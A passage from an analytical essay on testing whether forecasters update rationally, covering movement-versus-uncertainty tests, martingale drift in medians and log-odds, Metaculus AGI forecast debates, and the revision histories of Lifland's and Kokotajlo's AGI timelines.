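| Underreaction (β = 0.5) | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Base-rate neglect and overreaction both make movement exceed uncertainty reduction, but overreaction makes people too sure, while base-rate neglect leaves them too unsure. Confirmation bias and underreaction both make movement fall short of uncertainty reduction, but people become too sure with confirmation bias and stay too unsure with underreaction. A tester who sees only the stated probabilities can compute the gap between the last two columns but can't compare either column with the top row, and so can't tell from a positive gap which bias caused it.

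For a single signal, these signs hold only if the starting probability is correct and is not 50%. For a long run of equally strong, independent signals that starts from 50%, they always hold for overreaction and underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin could prove the results for confirmation bias and base-rate neglect only when the bias is strong. Their proofs require $\alpha$ above 2 for confirmation bias and, when signals are 80% reliable, $\alpha$ below 0.25 for base-rate neglect. Their simulations suggest that the results hold more widely.

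The size of the gap also doesn't reliably show the size of the bias. In a simulation with 20 signals followed by the outcome, an $\alpha$ of 0.75 produced 2.44 times as much movement as uncertainty reduction, while an $\alpha$ of 1.25 lowered the ratio only to 0.90. Very strong confirmation bias can raise the ratio above 1 when the series includes the outcome, because a forecaster who is almost certain of the wrong answer makes one very large move at the end.

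### How much data the test needs

A researcher averages movement minus uncertainty reduction over many updates and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The usual statistical approximation fails if the data contain thousands of tiny movements, as in the campaign without a gaffe. Augenblick and Rabin therefore suggest using the test only when total movement across all series is at least 3. They chose this number after simulating over 300,000 mixtures of possible movements. When total movement was 3, a test that should reject Bayesians 5% of the time rejected them less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures.

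Twelve resolved questions that start at 50% produce a total movement of 3 on average, but it takes more than 60 questions that start at 5% to produce as much. As with pooled revisions, the questions should also be reasonably independent.

Reporting noise always adds movement. If each report contains a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, excess movement rises by $2\sigma^2$ per update. The effect is small when there is plenty of real news. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, errors that mostly stayed within 5 points either way raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction only from 1 to 1.02. Noise matters more on long-running questions. If a forecaster starts at 10% and reports every month for five years, with a typical error of 2 points, the errors add about 0.048 to an expected movement of 0.09. A rational forecaster would then appear to move about 50% too much.

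### Volunteers, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20% with the final jump to the known outcome included and by 32% without it, so the final surprises did not create the excess. Reporting noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would require a typical error of about 13 percentage points when a forecaster's true belief was 50%. Excess movement seems to be a lasting habit, since forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

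The second data set came from Fangraphs, a website that updates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% less than their uncertainty fell. Baseball may have changed since the earlier games were played. If teams used to hold a certain lead 90% of the time and now always hold it, the algorithm will give the leading team too low a chance until the game ends.

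Movement and uncertainty reduction were closest to equal for prices on the betting exchange Betfair. A contract that pays $1 if a team wins and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Across more than seven million transactions on nearly 300,000 sporting events, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%. Removing very small trades lowered this excess to 1.2%. The average excess was small partly because prices moved too much early in games and too little towards the end, and these errors offset each other.

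### Weak news and strong news

Augenblick and colleagues think the strength of the news explains the change. People usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much to revise their beliefs, so they treat it as roughly average in strength. They therefore revise too much after weak news and too little after strong news.

They first tested this with 500 participants and two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. The computer picked a deck at random and showed one card, and the participant stated the probability that it came from each deck. Changing the mix of suits made the card anything from almost uninformative to nearly conclusive. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. On the curve fitted to their answers, people said about 56.5% when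 the card justified 55%, and about 83% when it justified 90%. Overreaction changed to underreaction at about 64%. Earlier experiments of this kind had not used single signals that justified less than 60%, which helps explain why psychologists had concluded that people mostly underreact.

In a second setting, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game unfolded. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about the result, and fans gave such events about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave events in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

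Nobody can observe the true strength of news in a real market, so the researchers used the time left as a substitute, because today's news is usually more informative about tomorrow than about three months from now. In prices for options on the S&P 500 stock index, implied probabilities moved too much when expiry was far away. Within two weeks of expiry, movement was equal to or below uncertainty reduction. Betfair prices showed a similar pattern. In the 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. A Bayesian market would give a constant of zero and a slope of one. The constant was positive and the slope was below one, as their theory predicts. The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence, because base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement and market prices reflect more than beliefs.

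How strongly people react to new information depends on more than signal strength. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and found that they underreacted when judging the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting what would happen next. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) includes a summary of survey research on economic forecasts, which lists more overreaction at long horizons and more underreaction at short ones. If AI forecasters behave similarly, those who predict milestones decades away would tend to overreact, but this is conjecture.

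### Small steps and accuracy

Excess movement doesn't mean forecasters should simply shrink their updates. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people from the same geopolitical tournament on 481 questions. They used the frequency and size of each person's updates to predict accuracy on a separate set of questions. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones, on a scale that runs to 2 instead of 1. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

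Small updates and frequent updates helped for different reasons. People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but they improved as new information came in. The tournament's best performers, the "superforecasters", made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 11 points on average, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

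Atanasov and colleagues then recalculated each person's forecasts with every update made up to 30% larger or smaller, and scored the last forecast on each question. On this measure, people underreacted slightly. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved Brier scores by only 0.3%, although 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates. Shrinking the updates worsened scores by up to 4%.

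In an appendix, however, they also applied the movement test and found too much movement on average. Only the people who made small updates came close to the Bayesian standard, partly because movement is calculated as a sum of squared updates. The two results can both be right, because the replay measured where people ended up, while the movement test counted every update along the way. Someone who forgets part of what they knew will move too much and still finish too close to 50%, as in the base-rate neglect row of the table above. Smaller updates would reduce this person's swings but leave their last forecast even further from where it should be. Nobody has shown that this happened in the tournament.

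### Why a series of dates is not enough

The movement test works because you can also tell from a probability how uncertain the forecaster is. A forecaster at 50%, for example, has an uncertainty of 0.25. You can't tell this from an expected date. Someone who says "2035" could be sure to within a year, or could think anything between next year and 2100 is possible. A five-year revision would be shocking in the first case but routine in the second.

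Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, any series of expected values could be almost certain for some Bayesian. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2035. They think there is a 99% chance that next year's news will move the expected date to 2030 and a 1% chance that it will reveal an obstacle that moves it to 2530. The average revision is zero:

$$0.99 \times (-5) + 0.01 \times 495 = 0$$

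An outsider will almost certainly see the date move five years earlier, and the same could happen the next year. We can learn slightly more from dates than the general theorem allows, because a milestone that hasn't happened cannot arrive in the past. This limits how likely a large move to a later date can be. If the expected date is four years away, the chance that it will suddenly become nine years away can't be more than 4/9. No similar limit applies to moves to earlier dates.

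Testing expected dates requires the variance of the forecaster's distribution, because the average movement of expected values must equal the average fall in that variance. Suppose a forecaster's expected dates are 2035, 2030, 2036 and 2031. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 25 + 36 + 25 = 86 squared years. If the forecaster's standard deviation fell from 10 years to 4 over the same period, the variance fell by 84 and the movement was about as large as expected. If it fell only from 5 years to 4, the variance fell by 9 and the movement was far larger than expected. Knowing the earliest and latest possible dates would also limit the expected movement, but few AI forecasters would rule out every date after 2100.

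Most published timelines give medians, which have the same problem. If the forecaster publishes a full distribution each time, anyone can read off the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and apply the movement test to that series. Tests at different cut-off dates are not independent, because one change of mind moves all the probabilities together.

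## When unbiased forecasts still move predictably

In April 2022, Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" dropped to 2033 within a week, after about a year around the 2040s. They were predicting when a single system would manage a set of tasks that included a kind of Turing test, the SAT college entrance exam and video games. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), connected the drop with the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently.

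Yudkowsky took the drop as a sign of poor reasoning. He wrote that a slightly better Bayesian makes the same update six years earlier, so that their remaining beliefs can follow a random walk, and then watches others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions." In May the date fell sharply again after the release of Gato, a model that handled both language and games, and he said the news hadn't changed his view. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quoted both remarks and objected that Yudkowsky had published no numerical forecast to compare with the Metaculus one.

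Gregory Lewis defended the forecasters on 15 May 2022 in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A rational forecaster's probabilities must form a martingale, but they need not follow a symmetric random walk, because rare large moves one way can balance frequent small moves the other, as they did for Carlsmith's worrier.

Two forecasts that start at 50% can both be martingales and still move very differently. The first moves one point up or down each week with equal probability, and takes 2,500 moves on average, or about 48 years, to reach 0% or 100%. The second is for an event whose 50% risk is spread evenly over the next ten years. The first week without the event lowers this forecast by about 0.05 points, while the event would raise it by 50. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that one-point changes in most weeks are consistent with rational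 updating under reasonable assumptions. Such changes would be rational for the first forecast but not for the second.

A commenter on Lewis's post accepted the mathematics but still thought Yudkowsky had a point. Sluggish updating is common, and sluggish forecasters produce one-directional runs more often than good ones do, so a run is some evidence of sluggishness. The commenter guessed that the runs seen on Metaculus were about twice as likely under sluggish updating, but admitted that the number was made up. At that ratio, someone who gave a forecaster a 50% chance of being sluggish should raise it to 67% after seeing a run. But the ratio depends on the question, because on some questions a perfect forecaster would usually produce a run too.

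### A deadline that gets closer

A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposed a market on a ten-sided die. Somebody rolls it once a day, and the market pays out if a zero comes up within ten days. At the start, the probability is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 65.1\%$$

After one miss, nine rolls remain and the probability is $1 - 0.9^9 = 61.3\%$. The first roll therefore has a 10% chance of raising the price by 34.9 points and a 90% chance of lowering it by 3.9 points. The average is unchanged:

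$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 61.3\% = 65.1\%$$

If no zero ever comes up, the price falls every day, from 65% to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 10%, then 0%. This happens in 34.9% of such markets. The traders in these markets would seem to have failed to learn, even though every price was exactly right.

The same mechanism can push a probability up. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of somebody who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers first work out how to align it with human goals, and that they could find a solution at any time. Each month without a solution slightly raises the probability of catastrophe, and a proven solution would sharply lower it. Share prices can behave this way after a takeover offer. In another commenter's example, a company trading at $100 a share receives an offer of $200 a share. Its price jumps to about $170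 and then rises slowly towards $200, unless the deal fails, in which case it falls back to about $100.

To check whether a deadline explains a drift, a researcher should collect every comparable question, including those where the event happened, and average all the revisions, counting the final jump. In the die markets, this average is zero, but if the researcher leaves out the markets where a zero came up, all the remaining revisions are negative.

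A deadline doesn't explain every steady decline, however. A Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April dropped almost every day between 28 February and 14 March 2022, from 69% to 14%. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Alexander wondered why nobody had noticed the trend and lowered the forecast all the way at once. One reader answered that a forecast of whether a radioactive iodine nucleus will decay by 1 April would also decline steadily until the nucleus decayed.

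This answer seems incomplete. A 69% chance over 32 days corresponds to a constant daily chance of about 3.6%. At that rate, the forecast should still have been 48% on 14 March, so the approaching deadline accounts for only 21 of the 55 points. Outdated forecasts in the Metaculus aggregate might explain some of the rest. They can't explain all of it, because the price of a Polymarket contract on Zelensky losing the presidency fell similarly, from 63% to 20%.

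The forecasters may also have been learning what the daily chance was. Suppose they began with a 69% probability that Russia was strong enough to have a 17% chance of taking the city each day, and a 31% probability that it could not take the city at all. Each day Kyiv held out would make the first possibility less likely. With no other news, a perfect Bayesian would lower the 69% to 37% after one week and 14% after two. The decline alone therefore can't prove that the forecasters were slow to update, though this example doesn't show that they were rational either, because its starting beliefs were invented to fit the two endpoints.

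Lewis also argued that drift doesn't require a deadline. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. A forecaster who agrees with that estimate should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not. The news might raise the probability to 63% two times out of three and lower it to 54% the other time, so the average change is zero. This effect is usually weaker than the deadline effect. If each piece of news points to the true winner 60% of the time, regardless of who that is, it will favour Macron only 52% of the time.

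Lewis uses calibration to check for sluggishness. Slow forecasters' first forecasts on a question may be well calibrated, but their later ones will become increasingly underconfident because they lag behind the evidence. Detecting this requires a long record over many resolved questions.

### A milestone that has not arrived

Timelines usually give a date, so the drift looks different. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster knows at the start of 2027 that a milestone has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. The expected wait is 10 years, but the median wait is 6.9 years because a few very long waits raise the average. The chance of arrival within the first year is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, which is slightly below 10% because the hazard applies only until the milestone arrives.

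| Forecast | Start of 2027 | A year later, if nothing has happened (90.5%) | If it arrived in 2027 (9.5%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | 2037.0 | 2038.0 | 2027.5 | 2037.0 |
| Median date | 2033.9 | 2034.9 | 2027.5 | 2034.2 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 33.0% | 25.9% | 100% | 33.0% |

If a year passes without the event, the expected date and the median date both move one year later. The expected date still doesn't change on average, because a 90.5% chance of moving one year later offsets a 9.5% chance of moving about nine and a half years earlier. The median's possible moves don't cancel out, for reasons the next part explains.

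Once a milestone arrives, its question closes and the forecaster stops revising, so every milestone that is still open has followed the event-free path so far. A forecaster with this hazard rate would say "ten years from now" every year until the milestone arrived, with a 37% chance of still saying it a decade later. Each of those forecasts would have been correct, though critics would probably call them a failure.

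Sampling only open questions is therefore a form of selection. Suppose ten milestones each have a hazard rate of 10% a year. After five years, about four have arrived, on average 7.7 years before their original expected date. The expected dates of the other six have each slipped by five years. Someone who looked only at forecasts for those six would conclude that forecasters were always too optimistic. To avoid this, a researcher should fix the list of questions at the start and keep those that later resolve.

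Nobody knows the hazard rate of an AI milestone, and this uncertainty can make unbiased forecast dates slip faster. If a forecaster thinks hazard rates of 5% and 20% a year are equally likely, the expected wait is 12.5 years. A year without the event makes the lower rate more plausible, so the expected date moves later by almost 1.6 years.

If the forecaster has published a full distribution, one can separate this drift from news by removing the part of the old distribution that covers the time that has passed and rescaling the rest to 100%. In the table, the forecaster gave 33.0% to arrival by the end of 2030, of which 9.5 points fell in 2027. A year later, if the milestone hasn't arrived, the old distribution implies (33.0 − 9.5)/90.5, or about 26%. A forecaster who now says 26% has updated only on the milestone not arriving, while one who says 35% has moved up by nine points for some other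 reason.

Removing the earliest dates from a distribution cannot make its mean or median earlier, whether the hazard rate is constant, rising or falling. Time passing without the event therefore can't explain why Kokotajlo's median became earlier twice in 2026. Surprising news about AI may have caused the changes, or he may have been catching up with old news, overreacting to new news or answering a different question.

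Forecasts can move towards earlier dates several times in a row and still be unbiased if each time there was a small chance of a very long delay, like the 1% risk of slipping to 2530 in the earlier example. This explanation assumes the forecaster took that chance into account beforehand, and their earlier distributions would show whether they gave such delays enough probability.

A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described how counting the same evidence repeatedly can also produce a steady trend. Suppose several experts become convinced of something because of one technical result, and announce it one after another. A listener who treats each announcement as independent evidence will keep moving in the same direction and may go too far. If so, the listener should move part of the way back rather than extrapolate the trend. Outcomes can help distinguish this from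 smoothing, because the outcome tends to fall further along the trend than the last forecast after smoothing, but short of it after double counting.

### Medians and log-odds can drift

In the table, the median moves later by an average of 0.29 years, or about three and a half months, each year. The forecaster knows this in advance, but adding three and a half months wouldn't improve the forecast, because the date would no longer be the median. In Nordhaus's revision regression, this unbiased forecaster's revisions could produce a positive intercept, which looks like bias.

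The martingale proof relied on the law of iterated expectations. *Conditional quantiles* (De Castro, Costa and colleagues, 2023) shows that this law does not hold in general for quantiles, which include the median. Medians can also drift towards earlier dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that a milestone needs a new invention and will arrive in 2040, and a 45% chance that it doesn't and will arrive in 2030. The median is 2040. If an experiment next year will show whether the invention is needed, the median will either stay at 2040 or drop to 2030, so on average it will fall by 4.5 years. The expected date is 2035.5, and on average the experiment will not change it.

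As with the movement test, it is easiest to use the probability of arrival by a fixed date. In this example, the chance of arrival by 2035 is 45% now and will be either 100% or zero after the experiment, which again averages 45%. If only medians are available, the correct test compares them with outcomes. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) uses the fact that outcomes should fall above a rational median as often as below it, whatever the forecaster knew when making the forecast. For AI milestones, this means counting how many arrive before the median date, regardless of how early or late each one is.

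Some researchers convert probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Log-odds generally aren't a martingale either. Take a forecaster at 80% who is equally likely to go to 90% or 70%. The probability stays at 80% on average, but the log-odds rise:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 1.52$$

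A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* derived the general result for probabilities that change continuously. For small changes, the expected drift in log-odds is approximately

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} - \frac{1}{p^2}\right) \times \text{variance of the change in } p$$

An unbiased forecast's log-odds drift upwards on average when the forecast is above 50%, downwards when it is below, and not at all at exactly 50%. Someone who tests for drift in log-odds will therefore find that good forecasters move, on average, further towards the side they already favour, and might mistake this for a bias. Repeating the test with plain probabilities would correct the mistake, because unbiased forecasts show no average drift in probability.

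### Looking back from the outcome

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, describe Alice, who updates perfectly about whether the world is in some good state, and Carroll, who already knows that it is. Alice expects her probability to stay the same on average, while Carroll expects it to rise. Suppose that Alice starts at 50% and will receive a report that is right 80% of the time. To Alice, 80% and 20% are equally likely next values. Carroll knows that the report will probably be favourable and expects an average of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. In general, for an event that does happen,

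$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{event happens}] = p_t + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_{t+1})}{p_t}$$

The variance here is the one Alice expects. In the example it is 0.09, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the 18-point rise.

Anyone who studies only events that happened is in Carroll's position. If they collect old forecasts of AI achievements that have since occurred, most of the probabilities will have risen, and it will seem that the forecasters should have expected those achievements. Checking this requires adding the achievements that people forecast with similar confidence but that did not occur by their deadlines.

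In a second paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that with more than two possibilities, even a good forecaster's expected probability for a false hypothesis can rise at first if the hypothesis is close to the truth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first tosses may strengthen the belief that it does so 55% of the time, because they count against probabilities that are much further off. The expected probability can fall and rise again many times before it goes to zero.

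Hindsight also affects Yudkowsky's claim to have been ahead of others. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is a well-calibrated 90%, while an overconfident forecaster says 99% on all ten. Nine of the events happen, so the consensus moves towards this forecaster nine times out of ten. But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the consensus's 0.090. Finding out who was better requires dated numbers from both sides, scored on all the questions.

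Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that the April remark had implicitly predicted another shift on Metaculus within three years, which then came within a month. A commenter answered that such predictions are easy when the median is volatile, and gave an 80% chance that the date on a general-AI question would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both soon happened, as the date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later back to 2038. The date for weakly general AI had a similar history. According to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, it was already 2033 in 2020, before it moved to later years. Metaculus users may still have been slow to appreciate how quickly AI was improving, but neither date moved steadily in one direction.

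### Questions that change their meaning

One Metaculus user, commenting on Jotto999's post, explained why Gato had moved their date for weakly general AI from 2034 to 2026. The question required a single system that could handle both language tasks and game playing, and they had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Gato removed that doubt. Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. But Gato was still new evidence about what developers would choose to build, even if it revealed little about what they could build. Forecasters could test this explanation by also forecasting each task separately. If the combined date moves by eight years while the dates for the separate tasks barely change, the "single system" requirement is responsible.

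Editing a question's wording can move the forecast date even when there is no news. Jotto999 noted that Metaculus's main question about artificial general intelligence had ambiguities that could have kept it from ever resolving, and that another user had proposed clarifications. Researchers should save the wording with each forecast and start a new series when the wording changes. If forecasters answer both versions on the same day, the difference between their answers shows how much the edit moved the date. Researchers should run a similar check on surveys when the respondents change.

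The forecaster may also switch between the mean, the median and the mode, which is the single most likely value. Many surveys don't specify which they want, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note. Using nearly 4,000 answers about future income, they could reject the hypothesis that people were rationally reporting a mean or a median, but not that people were reporting a mode. The Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts fitted a mean. For a forecast made at the start of 2027 with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the mean is 2037, the median is late 2033, and the mode is the start of 2027, when the chance of arrival is highest. A forecaster who switched from the mean to the median would bring the date forward by about three years without changing any beliefs.

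Conditions have a similar effect, as when the AI Futures Project made its dates conditional on the fastest technically feasible development. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments don't slow AI down and 10% if they do, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The unconditional forecast is 45%. If the forecaster starts publishing only the forecast for no slowdown, the published figure immediately rises by 15 points. If they keep publishing the unconditional forecast and their estimate of the chance of a slowdown falls to 10%, it rises to 55%. Only the second change is a real revision, and it reflects a new view of politics, not of the technology. Publishing both conditional forecasts and the probability of the condition lets readers tell these cases apart.

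Conditional probabilities also need their own version of the martingale test. If a forecast assumes no slowdown, its revisions should average zero across the cases where no slowdown occurs. If a slowdown does occur, no outcome can settle the forecast, and including its revisions can create drift that doesn't come from any error by the forecaster.

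## How individual AI forecasters have revised their timelines

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out how Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) up to January 2026. By AGI the group means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2031 by April 2025, and 2035 by November 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. It later moved out to the end of 2030, then became earlier again in 2026.

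The group compiled these histories because newspapers had misreported its change of view. The Washington Post, for example, compared Kokotajlo's new median with 2027, the authors' most likely year when they published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. This made the delay look like three and a half years, from mid-2027 to December 2030. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two and a half years, from 2028, and the extra year came from comparing a mode with a median.

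These are Lifland's medians, with revisions in years. A minus sign means an earlier date.

| When | AGI median | Revision | Lifland's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | −10 | Faster progress than expected on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 | Not remembered exactly; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 | Not remembered exactly; partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
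| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 | Early versions of the group's timelines model; high scores on a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 | Two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | −0.5 | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | −1.5 | Faster progress in AI coding |

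Kokotajlo's record goes back further, but the early entries are less certain.

| When | AGI median | Revision | Kokotajlo's reason, or the basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | −20 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | −20 | A 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by then |
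| August 2021 | 2029 | −1 | – |
| December 2022 | 2027 | −2 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | +1 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; slower gains from pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | +1.5 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | +0.5 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | +0.5 | – |
| April 2026 | About July 2029 | −1.5 | Faster progress in AI coding |
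| August 2026 | November 2028 | −0.7 | New forecasting methods; forecast now assumes no slowdown |

The April 2026 revisions relied heavily on data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. The AI Futures Project had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

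### Counting continuations

Lifland's eight medians up to November 2025 give seven revisions, and so six pairs of successive revisions. In five of the six pairs, both revisions went in the same direction. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, whatever the previous one had been, the probability of at least five such continuations would be

$$\frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 10.9\%$$

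Smoothing tends to produce runs like this, but chance would also produce one this strong about one time in nine.

In April 2026, Lifland's median moved 1.5 years earlier, which brings the count to five continuations out of seven and raises the probability to 22.7%. This count excludes the half-year change in January, which may only reflect how the group records dates. The group records a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so "2035" in November became 2035.5, and "January 2035" then looked like a move earlier. If the change was real, the count is six continuations out of eight.

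Kokotajlo often repeated a date without changing it, and the sign test ignores those occasions.

| Series | Continuations | Probability of at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, to November 2025 | 5 of 6 | 10.9% |
| Lifland, adding April 2026 | 5 of 7 | 22.7% |
| Lifland, also counting January 2026 | 6 of 8 | 14.5% |
| Kokotajlo, to November 2025 | 5 of 6 | 10.9% |
| Kokotajlo, adding January 2026 | 6 of 7 | 6.3% |
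| Kokotajlo, adding April 2026 | 6 of 8 | 14.5% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 to April 2026 | 4 of 6 | 34.4% |

Up to November 2025, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's records together have ten continuations out of twelve, which independent coin tosses would match or beat only 1.9% of the time. But the two men work together, and both switched from earlier dates to later ones in the first seven months of 2025. If the same events caused both switches, the second record adds little evidence.

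The sign test also assumes that moves to earlier and later dates are equally likely, which efficiency does not require. A runs test avoids this assumption by taking the number of moves in each direction as given and calculating the probability that chance would arrange them in so few unbroken runs. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times and then later twice, which makes two runs. Only 2 of the 21 possible orders have so few, or 9.5%. For Kokotajlo's moves up to January 2026, the probability is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, the strongest result in either record. Adding April 2026 raises it to 7.1%, and also leaving out the two inferred medians raises it to 20%.

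### How much depends on a few numbers

The inferred medians depend on the assumed shape of Kokotajlo's distribution. If the hazard rate is constant, his 2018 estimate of a 30% chance by 2040 implies a median of about 2061, and his early 2020 estimate of a 40% chance implies about 2047. He would then have moved his median 14 years earlier rather than 20. The next entry is for the "point of no return," which need not come at the same time as AGI, so part of the drop from 2050 to 2030 may reflect a change in what he was forecasting.

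Rounding affects the later entries. Kokotajlo said "~EOY 2029" in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November, which counts as a six-month revision under the half-year rule. If he meant the same date both times, every count that includes both forecasts should have one fewer continuation for him.

Even dates given to the month contain some noise. In August 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, an AI that matches the best experts at virtually everything. That order makes little sense, because TED-AI should already be able to do AI research. Another forecaster, commenting on the April update, first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked again and found them close to Lifland's. They added that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

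The gaps between forecasts are also uneven. The sign test gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision, which covers more than two years of news, and his January 2026 revision, which covers two months. Medians also tend to move later while a milestone has not been reached, so a revision after a long gap is more likely to be to a later date.

Nordhaus's regression uses the sizes of the revisions as well as their directions. For Lifland's six pairs, the slope is 0.70, which would imply heavy smoothing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.6. Removing the first pair, the revisions of −10 and −12 years, cuts the slope to 0.36. The regression on all six pairs would have predicted that Lifland's next revision would move the date about two years later, but it moved the date earlier.

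Six pairs of successive revisions were unlikely to give a clear answer. If a forecaster smooths with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the news is normally distributed, about two thirds of revisions would go in the same direction as the previous one. Matching directions in five of six pairs are roughly 2.8 times as likely for this forecaster as for one whose revisions are unrelated, and in five of seven pairs only 1.9 times as likely. Reliably detecting this much smoothing would take about 50 pairs, or more than 12 years of quarterly updates.

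### A new condition in August 2026

The forecasts after April have a different target from the earlier ones, because in August the group began to assume that nothing would slow AI development. Its supporting material had previously implied that the dates allowed for a slowdown, but in practice some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

Kokotajlo's TED-AI median moved eight months earlier in August, but nobody can tell from the dates how much of the shift came from the new condition. For example, suppose a forecaster had previously allowed a 15% chance that governments would delay a milestone for decades. Their old median would be the date by which their no-slowdown forecast reached about 59%, since 0.85 × 59% is about 50%. Excluding that possibility would move the median earlier, to the date by which the no-slowdown forecast reached 50%.

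The percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published in August make it possible to estimate the difference for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's distribution is fairly narrow, with a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, so the difference would be about three months. Lifland's has a very long tail, so the difference would be roughly one to two years. His median moved only about six months earlier, from mid-2030 to January 2030, so if his earlier forecasts had included such a slowdown, the evidence alone would have moved his date later.

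Kokotajlo's August forecast also moved in different directions depending on the summary statistic. The same reader noted that Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI went from 2027 to 2028 and his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, even though his median became earlier. Time passing without TED-AI would explain the two-point fall if he had previously given a 2.6% chance of arrival in the intervening months.

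If August and November counted as ordinary revisions, Kokotajlo would have eight continuations out of ten, and the sign test would give a p-value of 5.5%. It seems better to end the old series in April and start a new one in August.

### Several forecasters moving together

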